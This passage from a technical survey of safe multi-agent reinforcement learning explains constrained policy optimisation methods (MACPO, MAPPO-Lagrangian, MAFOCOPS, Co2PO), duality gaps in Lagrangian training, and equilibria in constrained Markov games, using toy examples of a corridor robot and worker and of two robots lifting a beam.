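If the policy is infeasible anyway, MACPO takes a recovery step. It ignores reward and changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the surrogate cost fastest for a given KL divergence. Suppose the robot has settled at x = 0.25 and the worker starts entering half the time, which raises expected harm to 0.125. Successive recovery steps reduce x to about 0.231, 0.212 and 0.194, and expected harm to 0.115, 0.106 and 0.097. The robot exceeds its limit until the third step, even though x = 0.25 met the limit when the robot chose it. Recovery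 takes several steps because the trust region, which prevents sudden mistakes, also limits the size of each correction.

### The 2021 experiments

Gu and colleagues built two collections of simulated tasks to test the method. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, several agents each control some of the joints of a simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant". In the ant tasks, the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. In another group, a running robot incurs a cost when it gets within 9 metres of a moving bomb. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, robotic arms lift or stack objects or fit a peg into a hole. One version of the peg task has 14 agents.

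The comparison included three methods without harm limits, IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO. All three keep updates small with a simpler technique, clipping the effect of large changes in an action's probability. IPPO trains the agents independently, MAPPO gives them a shared estimate of value during training, and HAPPO updates them in turn. The experiments also covered MAPPO-Lagrangian, which the same team introduced alongside MACPO and which replaces the constrained step with adjustable penalties on harm.

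Over five random seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought costs close to zero, while the three unconstrained methods largely broke the limits. MACPO lowered its cost steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less precise early in training, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its fixed number of five gradient steps per update, but it generally earned more reward than MACPO, and more than unconstrained MAPPO on the ant tasks. No method earned more than unconstrained HAPPO on any task, so satisfying the cost limits did reduce reward.

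These results are better evidence for MACPO than the theorem is, but they don't confirm the theorem, because training started from policies that broke the limits, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The updates were also far larger than the theory allows. In the MuJoCo tasks, each agent's policy could change by an average KL divergence of 0.0065 per update. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost advantage of 1, a change of that size would add 257 to the bound, but the limits ranged only from 0.2 to 5.

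The agents in these tests were parts of the same robot or pair of arms and shared one reward, so they had no reason to keep away from each other or take advantage of each other's caution. The experiments therefore show that a team can learn to coordinate under a limit, but they give little evidence about protecting an agent with its own interests.

### Cheaper updates and larger teams

MACPO needs a lot of computation, and Zhao and colleagues argue that its approximations make infeasible updates common, so that it wastes samples on recovery. Their alternative, MAFOCOPS, keeps the updates in turn but works out the ideal new policy before considering the network. Leaving out the dependence on earlier agents' new policies, the ideal policy has the form

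π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp([A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)] / β).

An action becomes more likely if it brings extra reward and less likely if it brings extra harm. The weight λ rises while the policy breaks the limit, and β controls how far the policy moves. In the corridor with y = 0.4, going earns 2 more than yielding and causes 0.4 more harm, so this formula moves the robot towards yielding once λ is above 5. MAFOCOPS then adjusts the network to bring its policy close to π*. This adjustment uses slopes but no curvature matrix. It discards sampled states in which the policy has already moved too far.

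Zhao and colleagues tested MAFOCOPS on eight Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, again with five seeds. They set the limits at half the cost that standard unconstrained methods had reached after a million samples. MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAFOCOPS all met the limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. MACPO did worse than MAFOCOPS in a task with six agents. MAFOCOPS also used less memory and ran faster, especially with more agents. In harder tasks with simulated robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe, and MACPO finished with less reward than MAFOCOPS.

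The comparison is not entirely even. Zhao and colleagues tuned MAPPO-Lagrangian separately for each type of task, because its results depended heavily on its settings, but used the same settings throughout for the other two constrained methods. Their practical algorithm also departs from its theory by fixing β instead of solving for it and by setting one hard-to-measure term in the update of λ to zero.

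Methods like MACPO also scale badly to large teams, because they use information about the whole system in training. In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) let each agent use information only from agents within a fixed number of links in a network. This makes the advantage estimate less accurate, because it leaves out agents farther away. They bound the resulting error and claim that updates in turn can still improve the team's reward and satisfy the limits. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, their algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, improved considerably with a range of three or more links. They report that it then came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian or beat it in some tasks.

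Limited information is a reasonable assumption for a fleet of drones that can't all communicate with one another, though the drones still need a common training procedure. Other researchers have used graph neural networks, which pass information between connected agents, to train larger teams under several constraints at once, but those agents also learn as a team.

### Warning the others before harm occurs

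The more recent *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) tries to prevent harm through communication. It argues that much of the harm in cooperative teams comes from bad timing or from agents not knowing what the others intend. In the method, also called Co2PO, each agent estimates the risk of a harmful event within the next few steps. If the risk is high enough, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard with its situation, its intention, a signal about yielding and the estimated risk. Other agents read up to three messages from agents in similar situations before they act. An adjustable penalty on harm enforces the limit.

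Patel and Truong compared Co2PO with the older methods on seven tasks, with three seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four tasks, each agent controls part of one robot's body, and the reward is for speed. In the other three, called MultiGoal, agents move through a shared space to reach goals. In the table, "feasible return" is the highest reward reached during training while average cost was within the limit. The last three columns show average cost at the end of training.

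| Method | Feasible return, speed tasks | Final cost, speed tasks | Final cost, MultiGoal-1 | Final cost, MultiGoal-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 866 | 525.3 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| HAPPO | 1,023 | 536.1 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 76.5 | 59.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 56.3 | 76.3 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 78.8 | 71.3 |

On the speed tasks, Co2PO's feasible return was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's and more than twice MACPO's. MACPO kept its costs very low on three of these tasks and ended at 25.3 on the fourth, just above the limit. Its reward was so low that it now looks like a cautious baseline, at least with the standard settings Patel and Truong used. Feasible return does not measure safety, since even HAPPO gets a respectable score from its early policies, which are still harmless.

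Co2PO got its extra reward by allowing more harm. Its final average cost was below 25 on every speed task, but between 29% and 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded 25, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. These percentages may include episodes from early in training. Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million steps to reach a feasible policy, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 16,000. Co2PO's peak costs on the individual speed tasks were between 126 and 154, which doesn't match the average of 231 given in the paper's summary. Patel and Truong acknowledge that such violations during training may be unacceptable in some real systems.

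The MultiGoal tasks are the closest to the corridor, because the agents can get in each other's way as they pursue their goals. In one of them, no method incurred any cost. In the other two, every method ended above the cost limit, and every evaluation episode exceeded it. MACPO's final reward was slightly negative in both, so the agents had neither reached their goals nor avoided harm. Its guarantee does not apply here, because the theorem requires a feasible starting policy.

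Experiments with parts of Co2PO removed suggest that predicting harm matters more than sending messages. On one of the ant tasks, feasible return fell from 1,468 to 1,365 without the blackboard, and to 1,284 when every agent posted at every step. When Patel and Truong stopped training the risk estimate on actual harm, feasible return fell to 566 and the final cost rose from 11.3 to 28.2, above the limit.

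The risk estimate requires a cost signal at every step and a hand-chosen threshold for what counts as harmful. It also reflects how the other agents behaved during training, so it would probably become less reliable if a worker later changed their habits. Co2PO limits the average cost across the team, not the cost to each agent.

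## Training with a price on harm: Lagrange multipliers and where they fail

MACPO is designed to keep every update within the limits. A simpler approach lets the agents break a limit during training, but increases the penalty for harm until they stop. The penalty per unit of harm is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. In theory, a suitable λ can be used to find the best value that the limits allow for a single learner, but for a team whose members randomise independently, there may be no λ that leads to the best feasible policy.

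### How the price moves

With one limit, the agent maximises the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Each unit of expected harm above the limit costs the agent λ, and each unit below it earns a credit of λ. While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the agent has an ordinary learning problem with r − λc as its reward. After each policy update, the algorithm estimates the expected harm and adjusts the price:

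λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_c(π) − d)).

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy's harm is above the limit and falls while it is below, and β sets how fast it changes. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward harm. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier are called primal-dual methods.

Suppose, as in the MAFOCOPS example, that the worker in the corridor always enters with probability 0.4, so going is the robot's better choice as long as λ is below 5. Let β be 1, and let the robot switch to its best policy after every change in λ. At first the robot always goes, and expected harm is 0.3 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.3 per round and passes 5 after 17 rounds. The robot then yields every time, and λ falls by 0.1 per round until going is the better choice again. In the long run, the robot goes in one round out of four. Its average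 harm is 0.1, which meets the limit exactly, but in the rounds when it goes, expected harm is four times the limit.

The right price depends on the worker's behaviour. If the worker becomes more cautious and enters only 20% of the time, the robot gains by going until the price reaches 10. It therefore goes every time for about 50 rounds while the price climbs from 5 to 10, causing expected harm of 0.2, twice the limit. The update rule finds the new price without the designer's help, but it raises the price only while the robot is exceeding the limit.

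### The clipped objective of MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to a team. Each agent has one multiplier for each of its own limits. The algorithm combines the agent's reward advantage A with its cost advantages A_c,j, one for each limit j:

A_λ = A − Σⱼ λⱼ A_c,j.

When an action's A_λ is positive, its extra reward exceeds its extra harm weighted by the current multipliers. In the corridor, with x = 0.2 and y = 0.4, going has a reward advantage of 1.6 and a cost advantage of 0.32. With a multiplier of 3, the combined advantage is 0.64, so the robot should go more often. With a multiplier of 6, it is −0.32, so the robot should go less often.

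To keep updates small, the agent maximises the average over its sampled actions of

min(ρA_λ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_λ),

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2 and the robot used to go 20% of the time, raising that to 24% improves the objective when A_λ is positive, but going further adds nothing. When A_λ is negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 16%. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes without forbidding them, whereas MACPO's trust region sets a limit on the change.

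As in MACPO, the agents update in turn. The algorithm then adjusts each multiplier according to how far the agent is above or below the corresponding limit. It needs no curvature matrix or recovery step, so it is much easier to implement than MACPO, and it did well in the 2021 experiments. But the clipped objective doesn't stop an agent from breaking a limit while the multiplier is still too low.

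### Why prices work for a single learner

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best feasible return. This is because a feasible policy keeps harm at or below the limit, which means the multiplier term is never negative. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best feasible return. If the gap is zero, strong duality holds.

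In the corridor with y = 0.4, λ = 5 gives the lowest bound, and the Lagrangian is then 0.5 for every x. The best feasible policy, x = 0.25, also earns 0.5, so there is no duality gap. But the multiplier alone is not enough to identify that policy, because always going gives the same Lagrangian value, so a designer still has to find the right mixture.

Paternain and colleagues proved that a single learner never has a duality gap, provided that the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The second condition is called Slater's condition. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure,

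ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward and expected harm are both linear in ν. If an agent could follow either of two policies, with measures ν₁ and ν₂, then some third policy has the measure ½ν₁ + ½ν₂, and its reward and harm lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. The set of occupation measures is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The constrained problem becomes the maximisation of a linear function over a convex set, where prices give the exact answer.

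A neural network can't represent every policy perfectly, but the resulting error is bounded. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the policy can become an error of 0.1 in the measure. Paternain and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently flexible network makes the loss as small as desired.

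### Two teammates and a gap

Two robots can carry a heavy beam through a workshop, but only if both lift. At each encounter, each robot chooses 1 (lift) or 0 (leave it). If both lift, the team receives a reward of 2, but the beam endangers a nearby worker, which counts as a harm of 1. If only one lifts, the reward is −1 and the harm is 0. If neither lifts, both are 0. The harm limit is 0.5.

Let the robots lift independently with probabilities p and q. Their expected reward is

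2pq − p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = 4pq − p − q,

and expected harm is pq. For a given amount of harm, the reward is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens when p = q. The best feasible choice is p = q = √0.5, or about 71%, and the reward is 2 − √2, about 0.586.

With a multiplier λ on harm, the Lagrangian is 2 − 0.5λ when both agents lift and 0.5λ when neither does. It is always lower when only one lifts than when neither does. The bound is therefore the larger of the first two values. It is lowest at λ = 2, where both equal 1, so the duality gap is 1 − 0.586, or about 0.414.

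The gap comes entirely from mismatches. When each robot lifts 71% of the time, both lift together half the time, which adds 1 to the average reward. But only one lifts 41.4% of the time, which lowers the average reward by 0.414. No price closes the gap. Below a price of 2, the best policy is for both robots to always lift, and above 2, the best policy is for neither to lift. At exactly 2, both of those policies have a Lagrangian value of 1, while the best feasible policy has a value of 0.586.

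Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can happen in cooperative teams generally. When agents randomise independently, the probability of a joint action has to equal the product of the individual probabilities. For two agents, the occupation measure must satisfy

ν(s, a₁, a₂) · ν(s) = ν(s, a₁) · ν(s, a₂).

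This condition is quadratic, and the measures that satisfy it don't form a convex set. For example, "both lift" and "neither lifts" each satisfy it, but an even mixture of them doesn't. In the mixture, both robots lift with probability 0.5. Each robot lifts half the time, so independent choices would make that probability 0.25.

Their explanation of the gap also shows that the bound from the multipliers equals the best return within the limits for a team that can coordinate its random choices. Once the multipliers are fixed, the team has an ordinary cooperative problem without limits, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Agents can follow such a policy without coordinating random choices, so the bound is the same whether or not they can coordinate them. A gap appears exactly when every optimal coordinated policy requires the agents' random choices to be correlated.

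Chen and colleagues constructed a team problem with a gap of 0.75 and noted that other researchers had found a similar gap in potential games, which include some games between agents with different interests. They also pointed out that the difficulty comes from combining limits with independence. A single agent with limits can solve its problem by linear programming, and a team without limits can use standard planning methods. Both take polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for a team with limits.

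### Meeting the limit by taking turns

In the beam example, the multiplier moves back and forth around 2, and the robots switch between always lifting and never lifting instead of settling on the best independent policy. Over many rounds, they earn 1 on average and cause average harm of 0.5. These averages look better than anything the robots can do independently, and they respect the limit. But in half of the rounds the expected harm is 1, twice the limit.

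The same averages can mean very different things for the worker:

| How the robots choose | Average reward | Average harm | What the worker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, lifting 71% of the time | 0.586 | 0.5 | A 50% chance of harm at each encounter |
| By a shared coin toss at each encounter | 1 | 0.5 | A 50% chance of harm at each encounter |
| In turns, one month lifting and one month not | 1 | 0.5 | Harm at every encounter in one month, none in the next |
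| By one shared coin toss at the start | 1 | 0.5 | A 50% chance of harm at every encounter from then on |

A limit on the overall average allows all four. But a harmless month does not undo the injuries of the month before, and if different people work in alternate months, one of them bears all the harm. A company that stops training and installs the latest policy is also about as likely to get the policy that always endangers the worker as the one that never does. To rule this out, the limit has to apply to each policy the robots use, not just to the average over those policies.

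Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the multiplier method has the same weakness. They pick the final policy at random from all T rounds of training. Its expected reward falls short of the best independent policy's by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. The violation of the limits, weighted by the largest multipliers the algorithm allows, shrinks at the same rate but only down to 2Δ, where Δ is the duality gap, so more training may never eliminate the violation.

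As written, their bound counts every breach and subtracts nothing for safe rounds. This can't be right even for a single agent, because the corridor robot breaks its limit in a quarter of its rounds however long it trains, even though it has no duality gap. The bound makes sense only for the average over rounds, in which safe rounds offset harmful ones.

### Training without prices

Chen and colleagues also propose a method that uses no multipliers. In each round, the algorithm checks the limits in random order. If it finds one that the team breaks by more than a set tolerance, all agents update their policies to reduce that harm. Otherwise they update to increase reward. The random order helps prevent the team from getting stuck on a single limit. For reward, agent m's update is

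π′ₘ(a | s) ∝ πₘ(a | s) · exp(αQₘ(s, a)),

where α is the step size and Qₘ(s, a) is the expected total reward if agent m takes action a while the others follow their current policies. When a limit is broken, the expected total of the corresponding safety score takes the place of reward. The method picks its final policy only from rounds in which no limit was broken by more than the tolerance. For the person at risk, this is a real advantage over picking from all rounds, because a harmful policy cannot qualify by being averaged with a safe one.

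If both beam robots start by lifting half the time, this method increases p and q until harm reaches the limit, then keeps them close to 71%. If they start at 20%, lifting usually produces a mismatch, so both robots learn to lift less and less and end up earning almost nothing.

The general guarantee has its own error, which is of the order of what Chen and colleagues call the advantage gap, divided by (1 − γ)². The advantage gap is the largest difference, over all states, actions and policies, between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the agents' individual advantages. It is zero if the agents' contributions simply add up, but large for harm that takes two agents to cause. With the corridor's harm cost, the joint cost advantage of going and entering is 1 − xy, while the individual ones add up to x + y − 2xy. The difference is (1 − x)(1 − y), which approaches 1, the full harm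 of a collision, when both robots rarely proceed. The guarantee therefore gives no useful limit on collisions, even between two robots from the same team.

Neither method is always better. In the example with a gap of 0.75, the multiplier method produces an infeasible policy in every round. With a suitable starting point and a small step size, the alternative comes close to the best independent policy, in which each of two agents picks a certain action a quarter of the time. With α = 0.001, each probability is guaranteed to stay within 0.014 of its best value after about 51,000 rounds. In a second example, the multiplier method finds the optimal policy in one round, while the alternative never reaches a feasible policy from some starting points.

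The alternative's data needs grow more slowly than the multiplier method's as the target accuracy increases. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples with the alternative, compared with more than 32 times with the multiplier method. But these figures exclude the duality gap and the advantage gap, which extra samples can't reduce. Chen and colleagues recommend the alternative when agents' contributions are nearly additive, a condition that collisions don't fit well.

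### A claim that the gap is always zero

Khan and Subramanian (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*. They study teams in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where each agent sees only part of the state. They prove that strong duality holds even when the agents randomise independently, assuming finitely many actions, countably many possible observations and bounded costs. Their companion paper, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023), gives the same result and relaxes one of the bounds.

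The disagreement comes partly from the policies each analysis allows. Chen and colleagues' policies depend only on the current state, while Khan and Subramanian's can depend on everything an agent has observed and done so far. Agents with memory can keep track of time, so they can coordinate by following a shared schedule instead of a shared random signal.

Suppose the beam robots repeat their game forever, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 5 on total discounted harm. If they act independently and ignore the past, they can earn at most 5.86 in total. If they instead lift together at every second encounter, starting with the second, total harm is 4.74 and the team earns 9.47. The bound from prices is 10. A more complicated timetable reaches this bound exactly, and such a timetable exists for this game whenever γ is at least 0.5. However, under a timetable the worker is certain to be harmed at the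 scheduled times.

Memory doesn't help if the robots play only once. The one-shot game satisfies every assumption of the theorem, including Slater's condition, but its gap is still 0.414, so the theorem can't hold as stated.

The proof fails at the step where it mixes policies. That step requires a set that contains every mixture of its members and a Lagrangian that changes linearly with the mixture. Each way of mixing below meets only one of these requirements. Averaging each robot's lifting probability separately keeps their choices independent, but averaging "both lift" and "neither lifts" gives p = q = 0.5, which earns 0 instead of the halfway value of 1. Tossing one coin to choose between the two policies earns 1, but it correlates the robots' choices, so the mixture falls outside the set of independent policies.

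Khan and Subramanian take a different position in a later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), where they write that strong duality may fail when agents randomise independently and that it generally requires joint randomisation. They also prove that agents gain nothing by each separately drawing a whole policy at random at the start, because ordinary independent policies can produce the same outcomes. If the agents draw their policies jointly, for example by having one agent make the draw and tell the others, the set of outcomes becomes convex. When the number of possible observations is finite, a joint draw can achieve exactly the same outcomes as a coordinator who uses the team's common information to send random instructions at every step.

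A designer who controls the whole team can therefore remove the gap by giving the agents a shared source of randomness. To protect the worker, the agents should draw from it again at each encounter, because a single draw at the start could commit them to harming the worker every time.

### Making the price part of the state

Another response to oscillating multipliers is to give each agent's policy the current multiplier λ as an extra input. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) trains such policies, πᵢ(a | sᵢ, λ), in advance. During use, the multiplier keeps changing in response to the measured cost, and the agents change their behaviour with it. They also exchange multipliers with their neighbours in a communication network, so that all agents use nearly the same value.

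With a single robot, this can keep average harm steady even when the worker's behavior changes. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to go when λ is below 5 and yield when it is above. If the worker starts to enter 80% of the time instead of 40%, the robot's rule is out of date. But each round of going now raises λ by 0.7, while each round of yielding still lowers it by 0.1, so the robot ends up going in one round out of eight and average harm is still 0.1. Such a guarantee covers only the long-run average. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues explicitly aim at problems where temporary violations are acceptable, such as managing the load on a power grid.

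In the experiments, buildings schedule their electricity use under a shared capacity limit. Agents that communicated met their demand within the limit, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's, while agents that did not communicate stayed within it only by postponing their demand indefinitely. The method worked with 1,000 agents, whereas the centrally trained methods in the comparison can handle only dozens. The paper also proves that the remaining violation is bounded and shrinks as the network becomes better connected or the agents exchange messages more often.

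This scale relies on the strong assumption that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that the team's total reward and total cost are sums of terms that each involve one agent. Each agent's attainable combinations of reward and cost then form a convex set, as in the single-learner case, and the sum of these sets is also convex. Correlating the agents' choices therefore gains nothing over randomising independently, so the duality gap disappears.

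The same assumption excludes one agent harming another. A building that uses too much electricity adds to a total, but it doesn't change what happens inside the building next door. A robot that blocks a worker's path changes the worker's next state, and the collision cost xy can't be written as a term for the robot plus a term for the worker. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude many multi-robot problems, and traffic in which one vehicle delays another. For these they recommend methods that let agents affect one another's states, though these methods can handle far fewer agents.

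## Training agents with different interests: what counts as a solution and how learners reach it

Agents with separate rewards have no single best joint policy, so researchers usually look for a generalised Nash equilibrium. A game may have one such equilibrium, many or none, and the protected agent can fare very differently under equilibria that all meet the limit.

### Checking for an equilibrium

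Let Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) be the set of policies with which agent i keeps its own limits while the others follow π₋ᵢ. A feasible joint policy π* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i,

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(π*) for all πᵢ in Fᵢ(π*₋ᵢ).

The set Fᵢ changes with the other agents' behaviour. The corridor robot, for example, may go every time if the worker stays away, but only one time in ten if the worker always enters.

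We can check whether a joint policy is an equilibrium by testing each agent in turn while the others' policies stay fixed. The agent being tested faces its own constrained Markov decision process, with transitions, rewards and harm costs averaged over the others' actions. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) gives linear programs that find each player's best response in two-player games. If neither player can improve, the joint policy is an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is harder. The same paper turns the search into a single minimisation problem, but the solver has to find its global minimum.

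### Three equilibria in the corridor

With the worker fixed at y, the robot maximises 2x subject to xy ≤ 0.1. It therefore goes with probability 0.1/y, or every time if y is 0.1 or less. The worker's best response changes at x = 0.25, which leaves three cases:

- If x is below 0.25, the worker always enters, so the robot can go only 10% of the time.
- If x is above 0.25, the worker never enters, so the robot always goes.
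- If x is exactly 0.25, the worker may enter with any probability, but the robot stays at 0.25 only if 0.1/y = 0.25, which means y = 0.4.

| Equilibrium (x, y) | Expected harm | Worker's reward | Worker's avoidance cost | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.25, 0.4) | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The worker does best in the first equilibrium, where harm reaches the limit, and gives up the corridor entirely in the third, where there is no harm. The second equilibrium is no better for the worker than the third and is worse for the robot.

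Without a limit, the robot would always go, and (1, 0) would be the only equilibrium. The limit adds two equilibria but doesn't remove that one, because a worker who never enters is never hit. A stricter limit doesn't remove it either. With a limit of 0.01, the equilibria are (0.01, 1), (0.25, 0.04) and (1, 0). Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start and how they adapt, so a designer who wants the worker to be able to use the corridor needs something besides the harm limit.

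### When the protected agent must also keep the limit

The three equilibria assume that only the robot has to stay within the limit. The general definition allows this, because an agent that changes its policy has to stay within only its own limits. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021), for example, gives each player a separate constraint. If the agents share a limit, any agent that changes its policy has to keep the joint policy within that limit.

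The corridor's equilibria depend on whether the harm limit applies to both agents or only to the robot. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, expected harm is exactly at the limit of 0.1, and the worker earns 1.2. The worker could earn 1.4 by entering every time, but that would raise expected harm to 0.2. If the limit applies only to the robot, the worker makes that change, so (0.2, 0.5) is not an equilibrium. If the limit applies to both, (0.2, 0.5) is an equilibrium because neither agent can earn more without exceeding the limit.

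The same reasoning applies to every x from 0.1 to 0.25, with y = 0.1/x. The first two equilibria become the ends of a continuous range, along which the worker's reward falls from 2.2 to 1. The third equilibrium, (1, 0), remains.

Most of the learning methods below assume a shared limit. This simplifies the mathematics, but the agent that the limit protects must then give up reward to help keep it. A worker who has never heard of the limit is unlikely to do so.

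### When an equilibrium exists

Altman and Shwartz defined constrained Markov games in 2000 and gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually need a strong form of Slater's condition, which requires each agent to have a policy that stays within its limits with room to spare, whatever the other agents do.

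Without such a condition, one agent can leave another with no feasible policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, give an example with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1 and prefer it to be small. Each player's limit requires the other player's number to be at least 0.5. If both choose 0.5, both limits are met, but either player can do better by dropping to 0. This doesn't break its own limit, but it breaks the other player's, and the other player can't fix that. Each player has the same incentive at every feasible point, so the game has no equilibrium. If both limits applied to both players, neither could drop below 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5) would be an equilibrium.

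In harm terms, this is what can happen when a designer makes each agent responsible for harm that only someone else can prevent.

An equilibrium may not exist if the robot can meet its harm limit but can't get below it. Suppose a different worker wants to meet the robot to collect parcels. Entering earns this worker 2 if the robot goes and 0 if it yields, while the detour still earns 1, so the worker enters when x, the probability that the robot goes, is above 0.5. Contact still counts as harm, and the robot's harm limit is now zero, which it can meet by yielding but can never get below. If the worker enters at all, the robot has to yield every time, so the worker stops entering. If the worker never enters, the robot always goes, so the worker starts entering, and there is no equilibrium. Raising the limit to 0.1 creates one at x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, where y is the probability that the worker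 enters.

A 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen guarantees an equilibrium under shared limits if rewards are well behaved and the feasible set is convex. The corridor's feasible set is not convex, because the policies (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both give expected harm of 0.1, but the point halfway between them, (0.55, 0.55), gives about 0.3.

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that a solution exists without requiring the joint feasible set to be convex or each agent to have a feasible response to everything the others might do. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent's reward must be concave and its set of feasible policies convex. Whenever the agents reach a limit, each must also be able to move away from it. The corridor satisfies both conditions under a shared limit, since harm is proportional to x for any fixed y, and either agent can reduce harm by proceeding less often. In the proof, the agents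 respond one after another, because simultaneous best responses could take them outside the feasible set. The theorem covers games whose state does not change. Jordan and Kamgarpour list Markov games, where the concavity condition can fail, as an open problem.

Finding an equilibrium may take too long even when one exists. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) reports that the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known method is fast in general for the hardest of them. Just finding a feasible joint policy can also be very hard, even when the agents share a limit. Researchers have therefore studied games with special structure or looked for a kind of solution that is easier to find.

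### Potential games

A potential game has a single function Φ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own return:

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

In a cooperative game, the potential Φ is the shared return. Some games with separate rewards also have a potential, including congestion games, in which drivers choose routes and each road gets slower as more drivers use it.

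The corridor game has no exact potential function Φ. Suppose the robot yields and the worker enters. If the robot switches to going, it gains 2. The worker then gains 6 by switching to the detour. The robot loses 2 by going back to yielding, and the worker gains 2 by entering again. Both agents are back to their original actions, so Φ should be unchanged, but their payoff changes add up to a net gain of 8.

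Changing the robot's reward would fix this. The worker loses 8 in each collision. If the robot did too, the function Φ = 2x + 2y − 8xy would be a potential. Without such a change, the convergence results for potential games don't apply to the corridor.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) adds shared limits to these games and proves that any policy with the highest Φ among the feasible ones is an equilibrium. If an agent could gain by moving to another feasible policy, Φ would rise too, which is impossible at the maximum. The proof relies on every limit applying to every agent, because otherwise an agent's best move might leave the feasible set.

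Maximising Φ with a penalty on each unit of harm can fail, because potential games can have the same duality gap as the beam-lifting team. Alatur and colleagues show this with two agents who share a reward. The reward is 3 if both choose the first action, 4 if both choose the second, and 2 otherwise. Harm is 1 if both choose the second action and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.5. The best independent policies within this limit earn about 3.09, but the lowest upper bound that any penalty gives is 3.5. At that penalty, one of the best responses is for both agents always to choose the second action, which causes twice the permitted harm.

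#### Improving in turn

Alatur and colleagues avoid using Lagrange multipliers on the joint problem by changing one agent's policy at a time. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best feasible policy with the others' policies held fixed, but only the agent with the largest gain switches. The algorithm stops when no agent can find a large enough improvement.

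The restriction to one switch matters for safety. If the robot and the worker each proceed 10% of the time, expected harm is 0.01. If either one started proceeding every time, expected harm would rise only to 0.1, but if both did so at once, it would rise to 1.

The number of switches has a limit because each one raises Φ. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH in total. Each switch raises it by at least ε/2, where ε is the largest remaining gain the designer will accept, so there can be at most 2nH/ε switches, or 400 for two agents, ten steps and ε = 0.1.

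If each agent's solver returns a feasible policy, every joint policy the agents adopt is feasible. If a solver allows small constraint violations, the agents can get stuck at an infeasible joint policy that isn't an equilibrium.

The agents also need a feasible policy to start from. With one limit, the designer can in principle find one easily by treating the whole team as a single agent and minimising the expected harm. This is a team problem without limits, so at least one optimal policy doesn't randomise, and the agents can follow it without coordinating. Finding a feasible policy can be much harder with several limits.

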